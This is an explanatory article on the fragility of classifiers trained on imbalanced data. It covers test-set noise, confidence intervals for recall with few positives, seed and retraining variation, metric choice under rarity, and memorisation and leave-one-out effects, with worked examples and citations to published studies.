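# Fragility of Models Trained on Imbalanced Data: Retraining, Distribution Shift and Adversarial Inputs

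## Skewed training data and the ways a model can be fragile

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as card payments into fraudulent and legitimate, or chest X-rays into diseased and healthy. In machine learning, the program learns its sorting rule from a training set, a collection of cases that already have the correct answer, or label, attached. The classes are rarely similar in size. Google's teaching page *Datasets* gives the example of a set of card transactions of which less than 0.1% are fraudulent. The smaller class also tends to be the one people want to detect. In *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, Weiss (2012) makes this point about fraud, equipment failure and faulty welds.

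A model trained on skewed data can look accurate on average and still be fragile, meaning that its answers about rare cases change when someone retrains it, installs it in a different hospital or alters an input slightly. Its average accuracy hardly changes when this happens.

### Imbalance between classes and inside them

Class imbalance means that one class has far more training examples than another. *Survey on Imbalanced Data, Representation Learning and SEP Forecasting* (2023) lists the terms in use as "minority" or "tail" class for the smaller one and "majority" or "head" class for the larger one. "Rare class" and "common class" mean the same and are easier to tell apart.

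The imbalance ratio is the number of examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. It measures how skewed a dataset is, but not whether the skew is a problem. Real datasets frequently have ratios from 10 to more than 1,000, according to *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026). There is no agreed ratio at which a dataset becomes imbalanced. Weiss suggests that most practitioners would call a ratio below 2 marginal, one of about 10 modest and one above 1,000 extreme. In the surveys reviewed in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026), "severe" typically means a ratio above 50 or above 100, so a dataset at 99 to 1 is severe under the first cutoff but not the second.

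When a dataset has many classes, plotting their sizes from largest to smallest shows how the imbalance is distributed. In long-tailed data, a few large classes are followed by many small ones. A common model of this shape is exponential decay, in which each class has a fixed fraction of the previous class's examples. For example, with 100 classes, 500 examples in the largest and an imbalance ratio of 100, the smallest class has 5 examples, the fiftieth has about 51, and the twenty largest hold about 61% of the data. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) treats long-tailed data as a special kind of imbalanced data, with a large number of tail classes that together make up a significant part of the whole. A fraud dataset with only two classes is therefore imbalanced but not long-tailed.

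Class labels do not capture every kind of rarity. A group is a labelled part of the population, such as patients over eighty or cows photographed on a beach. A dataset can have as many cows as camels but almost no cows on beaches. A subtype is a distinct kind of case within a class, usually without its own label. Weiss gives the example of botulism among patients labelled only "sick", most of whom have something like a cold. Common classes have rare subtypes too. Weiss's standard example in *Mining with Rare Cases* is non-flying birds, such as the ostrich. Outside artificial data, the analyst usually does not know where the subtypes lie or how many there are.

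When a model predicts a number instead of a class, imbalance means that some parts of the numerical range have few examples. In *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021) built a dataset for estimating age from photographs of faces, in which the number of images per year of age ranges from 1 to 7,149. They also show why raw counts mislead on a continuous scale. If two ages have equally few photographs, the one with well-covered ages on either side is better off, because the model can learn from the photographs of neighbouring ages. Yang and colleagues therefore smooth the histogram of labels, so that each value's count includes some of the examples near it, and measure imbalance from the smoothed histogram.

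### One per cent, or one hundred examples

A class can be relatively rare, meaning it makes up a small share of the data, or absolutely rare, meaning it has few examples. Weiss compares a dataset of 10,000 positive and 1,000,000 negative examples with one of 10 positive and 1,000 negative. The proportions are identical, but the learning problems are very different because the positive class is relatively rare in both datasets and absolutely rare only in the second.

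A class with a small share of the data has limited influence on the average that training minimises. Having few examples limits what any learner could find out about the class, however heavily it is weighted, because ten examples leave most of the class's variation unseen. *A Review of Machine Learning Techniques in Imbalanced Data and Future Trends* (2023) notes that a class with a tiny share can still have enough examples if the whole dataset is big enough. Collecting more data from the same source therefore fixes absolute rarity (too few examples) but not relative rarity (too small a share). Weiss describes a subtype that grows from 3 examples to 300 as the dataset grows a hundredfold, but remains 1% of the data.

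Whether a class is absolutely rare depends on how many features describe each case and how complicated the boundary between the classes is, so no single threshold applies to every problem. One hundred examples may be ample when a single blood value separates sick patients from healthy ones, but far too few when the evidence is a faint texture in an X-ray. A class with one hundred examples may also include only ten of some subtype, so a subtype can be absolutely rare even when the class as a whole is not.

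### Why a rare class counts for little in training

Training uses a measure of error for each example, called the loss. A typical loss is near zero when the model gives the correct class a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the average loss over all examples as small as it can.

That average splits by class. With 100 positive cases in 10,000,

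average loss = 0.99 × (mean loss on negatives) + 0.01 × (mean loss on positives).

Suppose 1% of the examples are positive, and some adjustment would cut the mean loss on positives by 0.5, a big improvement, but raise the mean loss on negatives by 0.006. The first change lowers the overall average by 0.005 and the second raises it by 0.00594, so the average gets worse and training avoids the adjustment. Accuracy also weights each class by its frequency. Weiss works out in *Mining with Rarity* that at 90 to 10, performance on the common class counts nine times as much as performance on the rare class. At 99 to 1, it counts ninety-nine times as much. For continuous targets, *Imbalance in Regression Datasets* (2024) similarly observes that densely filled intervals influence the expected loss more than sparse ones.

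Neural networks add a complication because they usually learn from one small batch of examples at a time. Google's page describes a set of 200 sunflowers and 2 roses. A random batch of 20 from this set has no rose about 81% of the time. Over many batches, the roses still get their 1% of the weight, but they affect training only in the occasional batch that includes one.

The weights matter only where improving the fit to one class worsens the fit to the other. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) argues that even a very high imbalance ratio does little harm if the classes are well separated and the training set represents both sufficiently. Problems arise when positives and negatives overlap, or when there are too few positives to show where the overlap ends.

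### Ten thousand cases, one hundred positive

Suppose a screening program examines 10,000 people for a disease, and 100 of them (the positives) have it. The model gives each person a score between 0 and 1, often read as the probability of disease, and the program flags people who score above a threshold. The default threshold is usually 0.5, though Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* advises against it for imbalanced classes. Bayes' rule shows why, since when positives are 1% of the population, a correct probability exceeds 0.5 only if the evidence is more than 99 times as likely to come from a sick person as from a healthy one.

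Comparing the model's decisions with the true labels gives four counts, which make up the confusion matrix. For example, the model might catch 70 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flag 130 healthy people.

| | Actually positive | Actually negative |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 true positives | 130 false positives |
| Not flagged | 30 false negatives | 9,770 true negatives |

The standard measures are different fractions of this table:

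- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: 9,840 of 10,000, or 98.4%.
- Recall is the share of actual positives that the model flags: 70 of 100, or 70%. It rests on only 100 people, so its confidence interval is wide.
- Specificity is the share of actual negatives that the model leaves alone: 9,770 of 9,900, or 98.7%. The remaining 1.3% is the false positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 70 of 200, or 35%. Unlike recall and specificity, it depends directly on how common the disease is among the people screened.
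- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two: about 0.47.

A rule that labels everyone "negative" is correct for all 9,900 healthy people, so its accuracy is 99%, 0.6 percentage points higher than that of the model that catches 70 patients. But its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it flags nobody. For this reason, Google advises against using accuracy for imbalanced datasets.

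Each of these numbers is calculated at a particular threshold. Raising the threshold typically removes some true detections along with false alarms, so precision and recall often move in opposite directions. A small change in a score can also reverse a decision, as when a patient's score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5.

Recall can also conceal poor performance on a rare subtype, because it averages over subtypes. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example. A model with recall of 0.95 on a subtype that makes up 90% of the positives and 0.10 on the remaining 10% has an overall recall of 0.865. That looks respectable, but if the subtypes were forms of a disease, the model would miss nine in ten patients with the rarer form.

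### Fragile is different from inaccurate

A model is fragile when a small change in the training sample, random seed, deployment population or input causes a large change in its performance or in its decisions about individual cases. Strictly speaking, fragility to a new sample or seed is a property of the training procedure, because each run produces a different model.

The always-negative rule shows that a bad model can be perfectly stable. It misses every patient, and neither retraining nor tampering with an input changes its answer. A prediction is accurate if it is correct, and stable if an equally good model would have given the same one. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) make this distinction for single cases in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They train many copies of a model and sort the cases into those that all copies get right, those that all copies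 get wrong in the same way, and those on which the copies disagree. Accuracy and stability are related, because copies can disagree only if at least one is wrong, but a model can lack either one alone.

Average accuracy can hide both failures at once. Suppose three models screen the 10,000 people. Model A is the always-negative rule, which misses all 100 patients. Models B and C come from two runs of the same training procedure, and each misses 50 patients and raises 50 false alarms. All three models make 100 errors, so all three are 99% accurate. If B and C raise the same false alarms but have only 30 detected patients in common, each detects 20 patients that the other misses. They then disagree about 40 people, which is 0.4% of everyone screened and 40% of the sick.

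Recall would expose the problem with model A immediately, but not the disagreement between B and C, whose recall, precision and F1 are all exactly 50%. Finding that disagreement requires comparing their decisions case by case. The usual summary is the decision flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that give the same person or input different decisions. Some papers call this kind of disagreement churn. The flip rate has to be broken down by class because, as *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) explains, an average over an imbalanced test set can conceal which class the disagreements fall in.

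A model's overall performance can also be fragile. If a retrained version of the first screening model caught 40 patients instead of 70, with the same false alarms, accuracy would fall slightly, from 98.4% to 98.1%.

### The small changes

A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as a neural network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed isolates the effect of chance in training. Lockfisch and colleagues did this by training 50 copies of each network that differed only in the initial weights of the last layer.

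*Redrawing* means training again on a new sample from the same population. When researchers have no new sample, they train on a bootstrap copy of the old training set, made by drawing cases from it at random, with repeats allowed, until the copy is as large as the original.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the population a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Classes may become more or less frequent while the kinds of cases within each class stay the same (prior shift), or the proportions of groups or subtypes may change (mixture shift). A shift can also arise without a new population. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (Puetz, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on skewed targets and then requiring equal performance across the whole range already creates such a mismatch.

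An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model err, such as an image with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Chance plays a smaller part than in the other cases because the attacker searches for the alteration that does the most harm.

"Resampling" has two meanings in this literature. Sometimes it means redrawing the training data to measure fragility, as in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), which compares runs on resampled training data with runs on fixed data to see how much individual predictions move. Elsewhere, as in Maxson and colleagues, it means rebalancing the classes by duplicating, removing or synthesising examples, which is a proposed remedy for imbalance. Weiss adds that rebalancing leaves the underlying problem in place, because the training set may now be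 half positive while only 1% of the people who come to be screened are still positive.

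## Separating a fragile model from a noisy test score

The usual sign of fragility is a change in a model's score. For example, a hospital retrains its screening model and recall drops from 0.85 to 0.75. But recall on a rare class also varies from one test set to another, even when the model stays the same, because each test set contains few rare cases. This variation due to finite test sets is called test-set noise. Anyone who calls a model fragile has to show that its scores vary more than they would from test-set noise alone.

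### What forty positives can establish

Suppose a test set has 4,000 people, 40 of whom have the disease. The model finds 32 of the 40, so its recall is 0.80. It correctly classifies 3,762 of the 3,960 healthy people, so its specificity is 0.95. If the model has a fixed chance p of finding each new patient, the number it finds among n patients follows a binomial distribution, and the measured recall has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.80 and n = 40, this is 0.063, or about 6 percentage points. For specificity, n is 3,960 and the standard deviation is about a third of a percentage point.

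The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the measured value, which gives 0.68 to 0.92 for recall. It behaves badly when n is small or the score is close to 0 or 1. A model that found all 40 patients would get an interval of zero width, as if 40 cases had proved it perfect. The Wilson interval instead contains every true recall p for which the measured value lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p, with the standard deviation calculated from p itself. Writing r for the measured recall and z for 1.96, its ends are

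[ r + z²/2n ± z√( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval for sensitivity is about 0.65 to 0.90 for 32 out of 40, and 0.91 to 1 for 40 out of 40. The interval for specificity is much narrower, at about 0.943 to 0.957.

The drop in recall from 0.85 to 0.75 is weak evidence that the model is fragile, because with 40 positives it means only four fewer patients detected. If an unchanged model with a true recall of 0.80 were tested on two fresh sets of 40 positive patients, a difference of 9 points would be ordinary, and about one pair of tests in twenty would differ by more than 17 points. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval for recall to 5 points either side takes about 250 positives, which at a prevalence of 1% means testing about 25,000 people.

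The binomial formula is reasonably accurate on real data. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeatedly trained models on bootstrap copies of a dataset and tested them on the cases left out. In three classification tasks, the spread in accuracy was close to what the formula predicts from the size of the test set alone. But the formula assumes that errors are independent. If several X-rays come from the same patient, the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the true spread is wider.

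### Subtracting the noise

Now suppose that someone trains many models and scores each on its own fresh draw of n positives. Each model has a true recall p, the share it would find in an unlimited supply of patients. By the law of total variance, the spread in the measured recalls splits into two parts:

observed variance of recall = variance of true recall + mean of p(1 − p)/n.

Suppose the measured recalls average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and n is 40. The observed variance is 0.0064, and the noise term is about 0.16/40 = 0.004. The remaining 0.0024 comes from differences between the models, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05. So the models do differ, but more than 60% of the variance came from the test sets. If the observed standard deviation had been 0.063, test-set noise would have explained all of the variance.

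The observed standard deviation is itself an estimate, and a poor one if there are few runs. If the scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation of 0.08 from ten models has a 95% interval of about 0.055 to 0.146. That includes 0.063, so ten models are too few to rule out pure noise. A hundred models would be enough, because the interval would narrow to about 0.070 to 0.093. In small experiments the subtraction can also give a negative number. This suggests only that the experiment could not detect a difference between the models, which may still differ.

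### One test set for every model

Researchers usually score all their models on the same fixed test set, but the spread in scores can still include noise. Suppose 24 of the 40 patients are clear cases that every model finds, while the other 16 are borderline cases that each model has an even chance of finding, independently of one another. In a large population with this mixture, every model has a recall of 0.80. On these 40 patients, the number found varies like the number of heads in 16 coin flips, so recall has a variance of 16 × 0.25/40² = 0.0025 and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Equally good models therefore get visibly different scores, because there are too few borderline cases for chance differences to average out.

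Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proved the general version: on average, the variance of models' scores on a shared test set is at least as large as the variance of their true error rates. The paper also derives a correction. For each test case i, take the share eᵢ of models that get it wrong. Then

estimated variance of true error = n/(n − 1) × [ observed variance − (1/n²) × sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) ].

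Applying this to the positives alone gives the variance of true recall. In the example, if the observed standard deviation were 0.08, the models would account for a standard deviation of about 0.063, compared with 0.05 under the fresh-draw formula. Subtracting p(1 − p)/n removes too much variance when the test set is shared, because the clear cases add no random variation.

The correction can greatly reduce the measured variation between runs. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 0.149 points before correction and 0.033 after. Errors on different images appeared nearly independent. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs, another in 60.7%, and both in 21.8%, close to the 22.0% expected under independence. CIFAR-10's ten classes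 are equal in size, so the experiment doesn't show how a rare class would behave. When Jordan retrained BERT-Large, a language model, on a sentence-comparison task, the correction reduced the standard deviation only from 2.24 points to 2.08. These results don't establish whether variation between runs is harmless.

A shared test set also hides some of the uncertainty. In the example with 24 clear and 16 borderline patients, the full binomial variance is 0.004, and the coin flips account for only 0.0025 of it. The other 0.0015, a standard deviation of almost 4 points, comes from how many borderline patients are in the test set. With 20 of them instead of 16, the expected recall of every model would fall to 0.75, and retraining and rescoring on the same 40 patients would not reveal this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises some tests of large language models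 for reporting only the variation between runs and leaving out the variation from the choice of questions. The raw spread on a fixed test set can therefore understate the uncertainty in the models' recall, even though it overstates how much the models differ.

Bootstrapping the test set estimates the uncertainty in one trained model's score. The analyst makes a few hundred bootstrap copies of the test set and recalculates the score on each from the existing predictions, without retraining. For recall, the standard deviation of these scores is close to the binomial standard deviation, so the bootstrap is mainly useful for measures whose standard deviation has no simple formula, such as F1. Like the textbook interval, it shows no uncertainty in recall when a model found all 40 patients, because the model will find all the patients in every copy.

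### A thousand splits of two hundred tweets

A well-documented case of a widely varying test score comes from political science. In a 2019 guide to machine learning for public administration scholars, Anastasopoulos and Whitford built a classifier that decides whether a tweet from a US federal agency concerns the agency's moral reputation. They trained it on 140 labelled tweets, tested it on another 60, and reported a precision of 0.867. De Vos and Verberne (2021), in *Small data problems in political research*, reproduced that number exactly, then repeated the procedure with 1,000 different random splits of the 200 tweets. Precision ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Only 6 of the 1,000 runs matched or beat the published figure.

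de Vos and Verberne conclude that the model is highly unstable. Each new split changed the test tweets as well as the training tweets, however, so the spread mixes the two sources, and the noise turns out to be large enough to account for nearly all of it. With 82 positives among the 200 tweets (few positives, though not a severe imbalance), a test set held about 25. Mean recall was 0.30, so a typical model found seven or eight of these, and at a precision of 0.67 it must have flagged about 11 tweets in total. Precision depends only on the flagged tweets. For 11 of them the binomial standard deviation is √(0.67 × 0.33/11), or 0.14, the same as the observed spread.

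Recall also varied about as much as noise predicts, with an expected standard deviation of 0.09 and an observed one of 0.10. The share of negative tweets that the model correctly left unflagged varied more than noise predicts. Its standard deviation was 0.08, and noise accounts for about 0.05, which leaves around 0.06 for differences between the models. So the models probably did differ in how freely they flagged tweets. These estimates are rough. The test sets overlap because they come from the same 200 tweets, which makes the real noise smaller than the binomial figure, and the number of flagged tweets varies from run to run, which makes it larger.

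The case against the original classifier doesn't depend on the spread. Its average precision was far below the published figure. Discarding common and rare words had also removed 95% of the text, leaving a quarter of the 26,402 unlabelled tweets with no words. The published model labelled all of these empty tweets as being about moral reputation.

### A hundred seeds

Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, measured variation from retraining separately from variation due to the test sample. For nine methods on three text-classification tasks, they retrained each model with 100 seeds on fixed data and separately bootstrapped the test results 100 times. Some methods were classical, such as the support vector machine, which fits a boundary between classes. Others were transformers, neural networks pretrained on large amounts of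 text. The standard deviations below show how much the comparison between the two sources of variation can differ.

| Task and measure | Model | Test-set bootstrap | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news, F1 | Support vector machine | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Sentiment of financial news, F1 | BERT | 0.006 | 0.111 |
| Sentiment of financial news, F1 | XLNet | 0.014 | 0.209 |
| Fake-news detection, accuracy | BERT | 0.018 | 0.009 |
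| Yes-or-no questions, F1 | T5 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

Yuan and Zobel report that, on the sentiment task, bootstrap variation for the transformers was around a tenth of seed variation. A tenth of the standard deviation is a hundredth of the variance, so subtracting the noise would change almost nothing, and the spread must come from the models. This is strong evidence of fragility, of a kind the tweet study could not provide, but the result doesn't hold for every model and task. T5's scores varied only slightly more between seeds than between bootstrap samples, and BERT's accuracy on fake news varied less between seeds. The support vector machine's score was the same for every seed, but it was uncertain by about a point because the test set was finite.

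The study also shows that a narrow bootstrap interval for one training run doesn't indicate how the next run will score. The BERT run that Yuan and Zobel bootstrapped had an F1 of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.006, while the average over 100 seeds was 0.83. The sentiment test set had 969 sentences, about 13% of them in the smallest class. With only 40 rare cases, the values in the bootstrap column would have been much larger and the comparison much less clear.

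### Which measures hold steady when positives are few

Each measure has its own effective sample size, and for most of them it is far smaller than the test set. For the model that found 32 of 40 patients and raised 198 false alarms:

| Measure | Value | Cases that mostly determine its noise | Changes with how common the disease is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 40 positives | No |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 3,960 negatives | No |
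| Precision | 0.14 | 230 flagged people | Yes |
| F1 | 0.24 | Positives and flagged people | Yes |
| Macro-averaged recall | 0.875 | 40 positives | No |
| Area under the ROC curve | Needs all the scores | 40 positives | No |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Needs all the scores | Positives and the top-scoring negatives | Yes |

Precision is unusual because its sample size is the number of cases the model flags. Here it is calculated from 230 flagged people, and its standard deviation is only about 2 points. The tweet classifier flagged about 11 cases per test set, and a more conservative model may flag none, which leaves precision undefined. F1 is affected by the noise in both precision and recall.

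The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Researchers have long argued about whether to trust this area when positives are rare. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, tested it by simulation. They started from the records of about 3 million mental health patients with 149 predictors, where the event was self-harm within 90 days of a visit. They generated datasets with event rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84% and between 5,000 and 1,000,000 training cases, 2,500 times for each combination. Each time, they compared the cross-validated scores with performance on 1.6 million fresh cases. (Cross-validation divides the data into parts, or folds, and tests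 on each part a model trained on the others.)

The reliability of ROC area and recall depended on the number of events, while the reliability of specificity depended on the number of non-events. The reliability of precision, F1 and accuracy also depended on the event rate. The bias in ROC area had effectively vanished by about 1,837 events in the preprint, and the journal version reports near-zero bias with 1,000. Neither number is a general threshold, because Minus and colleagues did not vary how strongly the predictors relate to the outcome, but both are far above 40 events. With 40 positives and 3,960 negatives, a standard approximation puts the standard deviation of a ROC area of 0.85 at about 0.04, and ten times as many negatives would barely reduce it.

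The older objections to ROC area concern its usefulness more than its noise. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), a paper on forecasting wars, argues that ROC curves are generally inappropriate for rare events because they give non-events the same weight as events. *The precision: recall curve* (2015), a study of disease biomarkers, found ROC areas above 0.9 alongside precision-recall areas below 0.2 at a prevalence of 1%. Both objections are compatible with the simulation, because a ROC area of 0.9 can be a good estimate and still belong to a model whose alarms are mostly false. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out that ROC area does not change as the outcome becomes rarer, while precision falls.

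The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so the area under it responds to false alarms. When there are few positives, a single false alarm can change it sharply. If a model ranks all 40 patients above all 3,960 healthy people, the ROC and precision-recall areas are both 1. Moving one healthy person to the top of the ranking lowers the ROC area by 0.0003 and the precision-recall area (calculated as average precision) by 0.08. With 400 patients, the precision-recall area would fall by 0.014. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, recommend the measure for rare events but warn that no single metric gives an absolute index comparable across datasets. Random ranking gives a precision-recall area roughly equal to the share of positives, so 0.2 is far better than chance at a prevalence of 1% and hardly better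 than chance at 18%.

A macro average gives every class's score equal weight. This keeps the common class from dominating the result, but it also makes the result more sensitive to noise in the rare class's score. In the screening example, macro-averaged recall has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and over 99% of its variance comes from the 40 positives. In a ten-class problem where the rarest class has five test cases, one more error on those cases lowers that class's recall by 20 points and the macro average by 2.

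A model can score well on any of these summaries and still do badly on a rare subtype. Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, built 16 two-class datasets in which the rare class had several subtypes, each half the size of the one before. Across datasets, ROC area, macro-averaged recall and F1 correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with performance on the largest subtype, but at only 0.49 to 0.56 with performance on the smallest. Noise probably explains some of the gap, since it weakens correlations and the whole rare class had only 3 cases in one dataset and 15 in another. Worst-group accuracy measures performance on the weakest group directly, but it is calculated from the smallest sample of all.

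### Measuring the variation on purpose

A workable experiment starts with stratified splits, which keep the class proportions the same in the training and test sets. Stratifying is not enough if positives are very scarce. Minus and colleagues stratified their ten folds, but when there were fewer than ten events in total, some folds had none. Even with 40 positives, each of ten folds gets only four, so recall can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and most of the spread between folds is noise. Using fewer folds, or pooling the predictions from all folds before calculating recall, works better.

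The next step is to repeat the split and train several seeds on each one, for example five seeds on each of ten splits. After Jordan's correction for borderline cases, differences between seeds within a split come from chance in training. Differences between splits also include the effects of new training and test cases. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible to get a good estimate of average performance. Varying one source at a time, as they did with 200 runs for each, is better for finding out which source is responsible. But a thousand splits of 200 tweets still contain only 200 tweets, so dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of splits would make the result look far more certain than it is.

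The analyst should test both models on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the resulting reduction in variance "free", because the same cases tend to be easy for different models. Suppose model A finds 32 of the 40 patients and model B finds 28, all of them among A's 32. The 10-point difference has a standard deviation of 9.6 points if the results are treated as separate samples, and 4.7 points if they are paired. Even so, the models disagree on only four patients, and an exact sign test gives p = 0.125. With fewer than six disagreements, p stays above 0.05 even if they all favor the same model.

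Averaging over repeated runs helps further. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two language models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Using both is the right way to decide which training procedure is better on average, but measuring fragility also requires keeping the individual runs, because averaging removes the variation between them. The saved decisions can also be used to calculate the decision flip rate.

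The results should give the spread for each class separately, with the number of positives beside every score. For the screening model, the entry could read "recall 0.80 (32 of 40 positives, 95% interval 0.65 to 0.90), specificity 0.95 (3,762 of 3,960 negatives), with standard deviations across seeds of 0.05 and 0.003".

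## Retraining on a different sample

A hospital that retrains its screening model next year will train it on different patients. The new model will differ from the old one even if the disease and the population stay the same. How much it differs depends mostly on the number of rare cases in the training set.

### A boundary halfway between two averages

Suppose that a single blood value separates sick people from healthy ones, and that within each class the value varies around the class average with standard deviation s. A very simple learner estimates the two averages from n₀ healthy and n₁ sick training examples, then puts the decision boundary halfway between them. An average of n values has variance s²/n, and taking the midpoint of two independent averages divides the sum of their variances by four, so

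variance of the boundary = (s²/4)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

| Healthy examples | Sick examples | Imbalance ratio | Standard deviation of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | 99 | 0.050s |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.010s |
| 990,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 0.005s |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.071s |

The boundary's standard deviation depends mainly on the size of the smaller class. With 9,900 healthy and 100 sick examples, the sick ones contribute 99% of the variance. Doubling the healthy examples would leave the standard deviation at 0.050s, while doubling the sick ones would cut it to 0.036s. The ratio between the classes is a poor guide to the standard deviation. In the table, a ratio of 99 occurs with both 0.050s and 0.005s, and the largest standard deviation comes from a perfectly balanced training set.

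When retraining moves the decision boundary, the decision changes only for people who fall between the old and new boundaries. Suppose both classes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and their averages are 2s apart. If two models are trained on separate samples, each with 9,900 cases from one class and 100 from the other, their boundaries differ by about 0.057s on average. About 1.4% of each class then gets a different decision from the two models.

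A model that minimises total errors does not use the halfway boundary, which treats the classes alike. When 99% of people are healthy, the model moves the boundary toward the sick until a person on it is equally likely to be sick or healthy. (A threshold of 0.5 on a correct probability gives the same boundary.) Sick and healthy people are then equally common near the boundary, so a small movement changes the decision for about as many of each, but the affected share of the sick is about 99 times the affected share of the healthy. Accuracy hardly changes, because the new errors in one class roughly cancel the corrected errors in the other, but recall changes more because it depends only on the sick.

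Researchers often imitate a new sample with a bootstrap copy of the old one. If a training set of 2,000 has 20 rare examples, each has a 37% chance of being absent from a given copy, so a copy holds only about 13 distinct ones on average. The total number of rare entries, including repeats, also varies from about 11 to 29 in most copies. Repeating some examples and losing others does little harm to a learner that only needs the class average, but it matters more for a model that learns something separate from each example, because a subtype with a single example is missing from more than a third of the copies.

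### When one example carries a subtype

Large neural networks can learn the labels of individual training examples. Feldman gave this an exact definition in a theoretical paper of 2019. The memorisation score of training example i is

Pr[a model trained on all the data labels i correctly] − Pr[a model trained on all the data except i labels i correctly],

where the probabilities are over the random choices made in training. An ordinary photograph of a bee scores near 0, because the other bees teach the model how to label it. A mislabelled photograph scores near 1, because no other example supports its label. So does the only photograph of an unusual kind of bee. Feldman argued that a learner cannot tell the last two apart, and so has to memorise both if it is to do well on data with many rare subtypes.

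Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory on standard image collections. Estimating the scores directly would have taken millions of training runs, because they would have had to retrain about a hundred times without each image to average out chance. Instead, they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on the larger ImageNet, giving each network a random 70% of the training images. They then estimated each image's score from the difference between the networks trained with it and those trained without it.

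About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. So the memorised images were more useful than average, even though they included outliers and labelling errors.

The same networks showed which test images depended on which training images. In CIFAR-100, 888 of the 10,000 test images were at least 15 percentage points more likely to be classified correctly when a particular memorised image was in the training set, and 774 of them depended on only one such image. Feldman and Zhang then removed all these influential training images, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained 100 times. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 dependent images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

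Some of this dependence is an artefact of how the photographs were collected. Influences above 40 points almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. But more than 80% of the influences were smaller, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same set. CIFAR-100's classes are equal in size, so the experiment concerns rare subtypes within classes. It shows that balancing class counts does not prevent this dependence.

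Feldman and Zhang also tried a version of the experiment that needs less compute. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. The number of training images with memorisation scores above 0.25 dropped from 18,099 with full retraining to 38. Retraining only the last layer therefore misses most of the sensitivity to the sample, because the fixed layers have already learned from the examples that the experiment is supposed to leave out.

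The memorisation score describes what happens to the omitted example itself. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, wanted to know what happens to everyone else. They define the leave-one-out unfairness experienced by a person x as the largest change in the probability of any decision about x that results from removing one training example:

max over i and k of | Pr[a model trained on all the data gives x decision k] − Pr[a model trained without i gives x decision k] |.

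Black and Fredrikson trained one of their networks on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. It predicted with a confidence of 0.87 that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than that. When they removed a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education and a service job from the training data, the retrained network predicted that she did not. Removing him changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

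For each of five datasets, researchers removed 100 training examples one at a time (50 for a face-matching task), retraining the model each time, and counted the cases whose prediction changed at least once. The share was about 7% on a German credit dataset, 10% on the census data and 77% on face matching. Larger datasets gave no protection, as the share for a set of 60,000 clothing photographs was within a percentage point of the share for the credit dataset, which had 800 training examples. High confidence gave little protection either, since on most of the datasets many of the predictions that changed had a confidence above 0.9.

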